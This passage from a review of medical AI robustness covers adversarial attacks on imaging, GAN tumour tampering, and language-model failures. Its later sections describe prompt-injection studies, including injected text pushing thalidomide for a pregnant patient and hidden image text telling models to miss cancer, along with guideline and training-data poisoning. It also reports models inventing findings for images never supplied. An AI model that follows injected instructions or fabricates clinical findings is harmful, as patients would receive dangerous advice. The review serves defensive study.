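Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained both types to distinguish three kinds of kidney cancer on tissue slides, and both reached an AUROC of about 0.96. Under projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.0015,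 the convolutional network's AUROC fell to 0.43 and the transformer's to 0.83.

A second convolutional network, with more parameters and more pretraining, was about as vulnerable as the first, so neither size nor pretraining explains the transformer's advantage. The researchers found that the transformer's output was less sensitive to each pixel and that its internal representations of the cancer types were further apart. In the linear example, these would be smaller weights and a starting score further from the threshold.

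Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that pathology products should use transformers, but they base this mainly on extremely small changes to images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is less than half of the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit file can store. At an ε of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 64% of images with the convolutional network and 61% with the transformer, so the transformer had almost no advantage. They give this result less weight because they consider such changes to be on the edge of visibility, an estimate based on one doctor looking at three pieces of tissue. They tested nothing between 0.0015 and 0.1, which leaves out changes of about 0.01, the size that Bortsova's group found almost invisible on slides.

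In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) used federated learning to train vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the copies. The researchers left the image-reading part, a general-purpose vision transformer, unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it.

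With an ε of 0.01, projected gradient descent lowered accuracy from 85% to 38% on images of bowel tissue and from 90% to 77% on CT images of organs. These results are for the most robust of four ways to combine the hospitals' copies of the model. With the other three, accuracy on the bowel images fell below 5%. The transformer architecture did not protect the model against changes of this size.

Much of the problem seems to come from leaving the image reader unchanged. When the researchers retrained the whole model, three of the four versions kept between 75% and 89% accuracy on the organ images, even at an ε of 0.05. The fourth performed too badly, at about 5%, to show much about attacks. The study had no model trained on pooled data for comparison, so it can't show that federated learning makes a model more fragile. Federated learning does make full access to the model easier to get, because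 every participating hospital holds a copy. An intruder at the least secure hospital could use its copy to build an attack that works on the model all of them use.

It is less clear whether an attack built on one architecture works on another. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report that attacks built on one transformer fooled another 91% to 93% of the time, compared with roughly 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. This seems to contradict the pathology result, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used models trained on everyday photographs, without training them on the medical images. They also counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the model would have been wrong without the attack. They tested transfer only within each family, so the results don't show whether an attack built on a convolutional network would fool a transformer.

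*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image can also help an attacker, and that earlier studies have built effective attacks around it. A pathology laboratory has some reason to prefer a transformer, but it shouldn't count that choice as a defence.

### Does a realistic image limit the attacker?

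A change that a doctor can't see may still alter an image's measurable texture. Radiomic features are numbers that describe texture, shape and brightness in a scan, and the Fréchet Radiomic Distance compares these features between two sets of images. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), which introduced the measure, tested it on attacks against classifiers for seven medical datasets. The distance showed whether an attack was present and how strong it was, although the changes were practically invisible.

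Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, searched for image changes that would mislead a model while keeping the Fréchet radiomic distance at or below 0.05. The changes that met this constraint consistently had little effect. The researchers suggest that radiomic realism sets an intrinsic limit on attacks.

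That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers used only one search method, and it doesn't use the gradient, which made the aligned change in the linear example 224 times as strong as random noise. A stronger search might find changes that theirs missed. Also, the limit would constrain an attacker only if someone measured the distance, which a radiologist can't do by eye. A later section covers detectors.

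### Painting a tumour in or out

The attacks described so far do not change the anatomy in the image, so a radiologist who reads it independently can still reach the right diagnosis. Tampering that changes the anatomy can mislead the radiologist too.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used generative adversarial networks to add tumours to healthy patients' lung CT scans and remove them from the scans of patients with cancer. Such a system trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained one system on large nodules of the kind that suggest cancer, and another on tiny harmless ones. Each learned to fill a gap in a scan to match the surrounding tissue.

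Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. Thirty scans had tumours added, thirty had tumours removed and twenty were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so the tampering caused the misdiagnoses, not a lack of skill. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

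A lung cancer model that had won a major public competition did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. If a hospital had used this model as a second reader, the radiologist and the software would usually have agreed on the wrong answer.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Removing a tumour still deceived them about 90% of the time. Adding one deceived them 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures), less often than before. They also mistook genuine scans for altered ones and had little confidence in their judgements. Cruder tampering was much easier to spot. When software pasted tumours from other patients into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

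In a larger test at the University of Pittsburgh, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used a mammogram classifier with an AUROC of 0.82 and generated altered versions of its test images. Of the 44 cancer images the classifier had got right, 42 became "negative" after the generator removed the cancer. Of the 319 cancer-free images it had got right, 209 became "positive" after the generator added cancerous tissue. Overall, the tampering reversed 69% of the correct answers. Removing a cancer reversed the diagnosis more often than adding one. It is also more dangerous for the patient, because a false all-clear doesn't normally lead to more tests, as a false alarm does.

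Five breast radiologists tried to tell altered mammograms from genuine ones, and each spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Experience didn't seem to help, since the radiologist with the most years in breast imaging scored lowest. The researchers then trained them on 100 pairs of genuine and altered images. Two of the five improved clearly on new images and one got worse. One of the two who improved had also become more likely to call any image fake, and accepted only 49% of the genuine images as real.

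These figures probably overstate how well radiologists would spot fakes in practice, because the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes and half the images were fake. The images had a lower resolution than clinical mammograms, which may have hidden some clues and made the fakes easier to generate. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis, so the study can't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

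Even the best reader would not detect tampering accurately enough to be of much use in a clinic. That radiologist spotted 71% of the fakes and called about 6% of the genuine images fake. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, the radiologist would raise about 600 false alarms for each fake and still miss 29% of the fakes. Hospitals therefore can't realistically rely on radiologists to notice tampering. They would do better to protect the image file, for example with a digital signature from the scanner, as a later section explains.

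### How likely is an attack?

Billing fraud is the most plausible motive, because the person who gains from a wrong answer may also supply the image. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms that the lesion is dangerous. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs to get that confirmation. They start from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

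Adding a faint pattern to the patient's own photograph could be harder to detect than sending in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Medical images can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether a new image matches the patient's earlier ones. A faint pattern leaves the identifying features in place. If the dermatologist chose borderline lesions, even an expert who reviewed the photographs might find nothing wrong.

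The weak point of this scenario is its assumption that a model decides whether the insurer pays. If a billing code is enough, a dishonest doctor can enter a false one without knowing any machine learning. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues thought it seemed inevitable that insurers would start to require confirmation by an algorithm. Each insurer that does so increases the motive to alter images. The researchers point out that insurers could also alter images of mild disease to avoid paying for treatment, and that a drug company could alter scans that measure whether tumours have shrunk in a trial.

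Mirsky and colleagues list darker motives, including extortion, sabotage of research, murder and forcing a political candidate to step down. An outsider with one of these aims must reach someone else's scan before the radiologist reads it. With one hospital's permission, the researchers got into its radiology network and intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy, which the scanner had sent without effective encryption. The hospital's image archive supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic.

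Many archives have also been visible from the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 842 with a quick search, and Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Exposure may have changed since then. An outsider who can download a scan also can't necessarily replace it before a radiologist reads it. An intruder who can replace scans could instead lock the archive and demand a ransom, which takes less skill and brings in money sooner.

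There were no recorded real-world attacks when the warning first reached a wide audience. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose staff helped write the Science article, noted that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". According to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, the Science article's writers knew of no cutting-edge attack of this kind in healthcare. The experiments published since then, including those of 2026, show what an attacker could do but don't document a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack with a faint pattern would look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and few people would think to compare the file with the original.

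Accidental shift has a much stronger record of causing errors than deliberate changes do. The Hungarian mammography scanner in the previous section upset a model's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A change like that requires no motive, skill or break-in, and it affects every patient who uses the machine. For a hospital whose radiologists read every image, accidental shift is very probably the larger risk, and testing the model on a new scanner is a better use of limited time than testing it against gradient attacks.

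Deliberate attacks become a bigger concern when a payment or a decision to send a patient home depends only on the model's output. Accidental errors affect whichever patients have unusual images, and some of them cancel out in a hospital's overall results. An attacker can choose the patient, the direction of the error and a time when nobody else will look at the scan. An insurer that bases payments only on a model's output should therefore expect attempts to deceive it, even if nobody has ever attacked the same model in a hospital.

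## How do language models fail on unfamiliar, misleading or hostile clinical text?

A single sentence can make a language model go wrong, whereas altering a scan convincingly takes special software and access to the file. Often nobody means any harm. The model might change its advice because a patient typed in capitals, explain a laboratory test that doesn't exist, or describe a scan that nobody uploaded. Somebody can also hide an instruction in a document for the model to follow. Most of these failures show no sign of error, because the reply is usually as fluent as a correct one.

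### Harmless changes that alter the advice

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can ignore patients' typos, capitals and exaggeration, as doctors learn to. The study used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's sex mattered medically. It then changed each text in nine ways that kept the medical content. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone hesitant or dramatic. The rest added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower case or capitals.

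The researchers gave the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same message can produce different advice. After subtracting this background variation, the researchers found that the advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed in about 7% of cases on average, and in 13% when the tone was dramatic.

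The changes often led the models to recommend less care. Judged against clinicians' answers, the models wrongly told patients to look after themselves about 4 percentage points more often after the changes. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so other kinds of error must have become rarer. If a model sends home five more ill patients but stops calling in five healthy ones, its accuracy doesn't change, even though the patients are worse off. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

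On a separate set of 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, the models had to name the disease. Typos alone lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and the other changes lowered it by similar amounts. One weakness of the experiment is that the smaller Llama 3, itself one of the tested models, wrote four of the nine variations and classified the replies to patients, although the researchers checked both by hand. The tested models are also old now. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that the edits change answers, not that a given edit always changes them in the same direction.

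*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how 36 medical students and four models responded to 800 versions of clinical cases. The models changed their recommendations more than the students did when gender or tone changed. But the students changed theirs more than the models did when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. They recommended fewer tests and referrals and more care at home, perhaps because the rewriting had hidden or played down some clinical details. A model that only writes summaries can therefore still affect treatment by influencing the person who reads them.

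### Familiar questions in an unfamiliar form

Language models score very well on medical exam questions, which are widely available online. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the models perform when the question format changes slightly. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard collection, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them.

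All six models did worse on the changed questions. The two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 93% to 84%, and o3-mini, which fell from 96% to 79%. The other four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. Llama 3.3 lost the most, falling from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, which may be too strong a conclusion. To choose "none", a test-taker must be sure that every other option is wrong, which is harder than spotting the best one. No doctors took the changed test for comparison, and with only 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise.

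Unlike the softmax classifiers described earlier, these language models had a "none" option, but they still often chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment from the list. Whatever the explanation, a doctor who asks a model which of three diseases a patient has, when the patient has a fourth, could get one of those three as the answer.

Models released since then reason more, so the drop may well be smaller now. Researchers are also moving to tests that models can't have memorised. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built a test whose questions can be generated afresh, because models that do well on specialist exams still do worse on complex medical reasoning.

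### Details that don't exist

A clinical note can contain something false that a careful reader would query, such as a misheard drug name or a result from another patient. For *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and gave them to six language models. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of replies elaborated on the false detail.

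Omar says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the models often expanded on the falsehood, "offering confident explanations for non-existent conditions". Such a reply can do more harm than the original mistake. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar test name in a note may suspect a typing error, but a paragraph on what the result means makes the test look real. A one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced the problem, which suggests that the models can often recognise a doubtful detail but don't look for one unless warned.

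It is less clear how often this would happen in a hospital. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classifies the experiment as unlike real use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the facts. Real errors are more likely to be a wrong dose or the name of a real drug that the patient doesn't take. Those are harder to notice than an invented test, so the experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger.

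The percentage of replies with invented content is also a poor measure of harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a made-up reference and a made-up treatment plan count equally in that percentage, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. They tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and graded the errors by severity.

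### Images that nobody sent

Vision-language models can answer questions about images. If a scan fails to upload, the model receives only the question and should report that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often describe the missing image instead. The researchers asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

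Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Its answer was sometimes that there was no image or that the image was normal, but much more often it was a disease. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within minutes.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that one cause is the training data, which never include a question with a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. Instead, it answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People mostly publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the likeliest image shows disease. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why models invent findings and why those findings tend to be disease.

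The same behavior makes test scores misleading. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it the images. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned clues in the wording of the questions. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the X-ray.

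Ordinary software could catch a missing file before the question reaches the model, but it is less helpful when a file arrives too damaged to read. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) studied this problem with MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. They started with retinal photographs, skin photographs and radiology images that the model had interpreted correctly and confidently. They then added more and more noise or blur, and finally replaced the image with a black square. At every step, the model could answer that it didn't know.

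When images were damaged enough that MedGemma was confidently right no more often than a program that always gives the same answer, it still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the kind of damage. Some of those answers were correct, so the figures show how often MedGemma answered, not its error rate. Another model, Ovis, declined nearly every retinal and radiology question even when the image was undamaged. A model given the option to decline may not use it sensibly, a problem that a later section discusses.

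### Why a language model follows instructions in its data

A language model receives the developer's instructions and the patient's record as a single stream of tokens, so it has no barrier between commands and data. Ordinary software keeps the two apart. If a nurse types a database command into the notes field of a well-built record system, the system stores the words without running them.

Developers try to separate their instructions from the text in a document. They put markers around each part to show where it came from, and they train the model to give their instructions more weight. But the model processes the markers as tokens too, and the preference for developers' instructions is only a learned tendency, which can fail on text unlike the training examples.

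Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either. A discharge letter might contain a request for the family doctor to repeat a blood test in two weeks, which a good summary has to include. An attacker's instruction could be on the next line and look just as ordinary. The model has to report the request and disregard the attacker's instruction, and it can tell them apart only by their meaning and position.

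Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish direct prompt injection, where the injected instruction is in the user's own message, from indirect injection, where it is in something the model reads while doing its task, such as a web page or a note imported from another hospital. An attacker can use indirect injection without access to the software if they can get text into the record.

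### Injection into a conversation with a patient

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model went through each of twelve medical situations six times, three with an attack and three without.

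Every conversation had six turns, and the patient asked for treatment in the third. In the attacked conversations, a program added instructions to that message before it reached the model. For less dangerous advice, such as recommending red ginseng for high blood pressure, the added text used the patient's circumstances to make the advice sound reasonable. For the most dangerous advice, it supplied invented research reviews and guidelines. In one scenario, the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

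The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still present two turns later, even though the patient had asked about safety in between.

Lee and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) about situations with extremely high potential harm. That figure is probably a mistake. Their list has five such situations, which makes 45 attacked conversations, and the only refusals they describe there are Claude 3 Haiku's three for thalidomide. This suggests 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which they report for the next-lower level of harm. With either figure, the attack worked more than 90% of the time on the advice most likely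 to kill or injure someone.

In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on larger models. It worked in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five trials per model are too few to estimate the attack's success rate reliably, but they show that these models could fail this way.

The threat model limits what these results show. In the later test, malicious code in the patient's web browser changed the patient's message before sending it, so the model received the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user it is supposed to help. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the reply on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The results are more worrying for services where other companies' software handles messages in transit, or where patients might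 paste in text from unreliable sources.

### Injection through images and documents

An attacker can also write the instruction into a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe CT scans, tissue slides, photographs of melanomas and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They did this with and without an injected instruction to overlook the disease, which they placed in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

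| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text in the images was so small or faint that a person would hardly notice it. With GPT-4o and Reka Core, such text worked about as well as large, clear letters, but faint text was less effective with the two Claude models. The attacker only has to write a sentence, whereas the faint pixel patterns in the previous section required access to the model or a substitute, and a calculation for each image. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside, sometimes on a disc, so the images could already contain the text when they arrive.

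The 2026 review of testing methods also classifies this experiment as unrealistic because it involves deliberate misrepresentation, which is a strange objection to a study of attacks. A better objection is that the models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers without any attack, so no hospital should have relied on them for this job anyway.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with better models and 100 video clips of operations. The tasks included spotting bleeding and finding a surgical sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% of the time without an attack, 45% with misleading text in the prompt and 50% with misleading text on the screen throughout the clip. For o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, on-screen text lowered accuracy from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly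 at the start had a smaller effect, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9 percentage points.

Part of this study tested captions that wrongly stated whether a video showed bleeding. The model treats such a caption as evidence about the video, not as a command, just as other models accepted an invented blood test as part of a patient's history. So even a model that never followed instructions in its data could still be misled by a false statement there. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. On clips with real bleeding and a caption denying it, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, while o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%.

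Developers often connect a model to a library of guidelines so that it doesn't have to rely on memory, but false statements can reach the model through that library too. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with a real guideline extract and a copy that the researchers had altered in one respect. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

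The order of the two extracts affected the models' choices more than their content did. The models picked the first extract 73% of the time, so they were right in 82% of cases when the real guideline came first but only 37% when the altered one did. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation treated the two versions as equivalent.

Leaving out a drug warning appeared to fool the models more often than inserting an instruction to prefer the altered version, at about 62% against 44%. These figures are rough, because the paper's counts for the different alterations add up to around 12,000 decisions, more than the models made. The ranking still makes sense, because a missing warning leaves no odd text to notice, as an inserted command does. The same warning can also be missing without an attacker, when a guideline is outdated.

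### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also tamper with the text a model learns from. Developers train language models on more internet text than anyone can check in full. According to a summary by the health system NYU Langone, a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training data, or one word in every 100,000, with medical misinformation was enough to raise the risk of harmful output. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, puts the rise in harmful replies at 4.8% and notes that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

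Hospitals and companies also adapt finished models by training them on extra examples, which is called fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful examples based on real patient notes. The model then recommended vaccination for 20% of patients, down from 88%, and dangerous drug combinations for 60%, up from 1%. Malicious instructions in the prompt had similar effects without retraining.

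The fine-tuned models still did about as well on medical exams. The version trained to discourage vaccination scored 79% on MedQA, compared with 82% for one fine-tuned on clean examples. A hospital that checked a model with exam questions would probably miss the change. But this attack needed a large share of bad examples, and someone able to add them would already have a lot of control over the hospital's system.

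### Are newer models safer?

The success rates above 90% are much higher than those in a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). There, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. The models were acting as agents, so they could do things such as edit files or mark an email as read, and the attacker controlled part of an email, file or web page. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

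Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results depend heavily on what the researchers counted. The tests therefore don't show that injection became a tenth as effective within a few months.

| Test of Gemini 2.5 Pro | What counts as a trial | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Every attempt, including failed experiments | 8.5% |
| Competition, rerun | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 45% |
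| Lee and colleagues | Five repeats of one refined attack | 5 of 5 |

Participants in the competition refined their attacks by trial and error, and every failed draft lowered the success rate, whereas Lee and colleagues measured only attacks they had already designed. The competition also usually required the model to carry out the harmful action and then hide it from the user in its final reply, while Lee and colleagues counted any unsafe recommendation. Finally, competitors placed their text in outside material, which developers train models to distrust, while Lee and colleagues placed theirs in the user's own message.

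A low success rate per attempt is only partly reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The actual attempts were not independent, and at least one succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

A sensible attacker would also test an attack on their own account before putting it into a patient's record. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had once beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. That figure is more relevant than 0.5% to a hospital facing a prepared attacker. The competition favoured attackers in one way: they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone slipping a sentence into a referral letter would usually have to guess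 both.

Some newer models resist attacks better. The rerun attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. But newer or more capable models aren't always safer. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attacks, which seemed to depend more on how each company trains its models. Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 easier to attack than the older Llama 2. Asadi and colleagues found that, in some cases, the newest version of a model made up the contents of missing images more often than earlier versions did.

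No published medical test of injection seems to cover the models that hospitals could buy in late 2026. The study of surgical videos appeared in July 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025. The competition included some healthcare tasks but did not report them separately, and none of its scenarios shows how a current model would handle a false line in a real patient's notes. How a model handles such a line matters most where it can act without a clinician, as in the Utah prescription-renewal case described in the section on safe design.

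## Can a system recognise an image unlike those it was trained on?

Software can usually recognise an image of the wrong kind, such as a skin photograph sent to a retinal model. It does much worse with an image of the right kind that shows a disease the model never learned. These images are more dangerous because the model's answer will look plausible.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the training data each image is, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Developers rarely know which unfamiliar images will turn up, so they usually set the threshold using familiar ones, for example at the level where the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. Most detectors work on a trained model without changing it.

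### Checking the file and the picture first

The simplest check uses only the information stored with the image. A radiograph's file normally lists the machine, the body part, the view and the patient's age, and software can compare these entries with the range the developer tested. If the developer tested a model only on frontal chest images of adults, the software rejects a file marked "knee" or "aged 6". The check takes almost no time, and staff can see exactly why the software rejected a file. But it can't detect an incorrect entry or an unexpected disease.

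Software can also measure simple properties of the picture. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, VUNO's researchers used 39 measurements of brightness, colour, texture and shape to separate retinal photographs from other images. They fed the measurements to a set of decision trees and compared the trees with a deep network, using 61,143 images in all. Both methods had an AUROC of 1.000. The trees relied most on whether the picture was round, had dark corners and was smooth in texture.

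The trees took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183 on the same processor, but the network spent 173 of those loading the image and the model. After loading, the network needed 10 milliseconds and the trees 16, so a clinic that kept the network in memory would gain little speed by using the trees. A better reason to choose them is that staff can understand why the trees rejected an image.

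The test was also easy, because both methods learned from examples of what to accept and reject, and the outside test contained only kinds of image that were also in the training data. Those to reject were wide-angle images of the retina, skin photographs and colonoscopy pictures. A photograph of a retina with an unlisted disease is still round with dark corners, so it would pass.

### Using the model's own scores

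A detector can also use the diagnostic model's output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed taking the highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flagging the image if it is low. With raw class scores z₁, z₂, …, the formula is:

MSP(x) = max over k of e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j)

This works only if unfamiliar images make the model less confident, and often they don't, partly because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. The energy score keeps that level:

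E(x) = −log Σⱼ e^(z_j)

Familiar images tend to produce high raw scores, and so a low (strongly negative) energy. If the chest classifier from the earlier softmax example, which had no output for lung tumours, gives an ordinary pneumonia image higher raw scores than it gave the tumour, the pneumonia image will have the lower energy.

| Image | Normal | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
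| Pneumonia (familiar) | 5 | 9 | 4.5 | 97% | −9.0 |
| Lung tumour (unfamiliar) | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 97% | −5.0 |

The tumour and pneumonia images have the same MSP, so no MSP threshold can separate them. A rule that flags any energy above −7 flags the tumour image and accepts the pneumonia image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the energy score, gives a real pair of everyday images with nearly equal softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the unfamiliar one.

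Energy still depends on how strongly the image resembles the known classes. If the tumour looked enough like pneumonia to get the same scores of 5, 9 and 4.5, neither method could detect it.

### Measuring distance from the training images

Before its final step, an image network condenses the picture into a list of numbers, h, called features. A small vision transformer might use 384. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

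Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because some features vary a lot among familiar images and others hardly at all. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

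For example, a model might have one class and two unrelated features, both averaging 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. A familiar image with features (3, 0.1) has a Mahalanobis score of (3/2)² + (0.1/0.2)² = 2.5. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 1) has a score of (1/2)² + (1/0.2)² = 25.25. The unfamiliar image is closer to the average in ordinary distance (1.4 against 3.0), but its Mahalanobis score is higher because its second feature is five standard deviations from the average.

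*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates this distance at every layer of the network and combines the results using a learned weight for each layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex patterns.

Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single cloud of points. The nearest-neighbour method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) doesn't assume any shape. It scales every feature list to length 1, sorts the training images by their distance from the new one, and uses the distance to the k-th closest:

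D(x) = ‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎‖

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature list of the k-th closest training image. If k is 10, a new image counts as familiar only if at least ten training images are nearby.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original features and ĥ is the rebuilt version.

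This score has the same weakness as ordinary distance, since the autoencoder always rebuilds some features less accurately than others. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply the Mahalanobis correction to the error r = h − ĥ:

MaRS(x) = rᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ r

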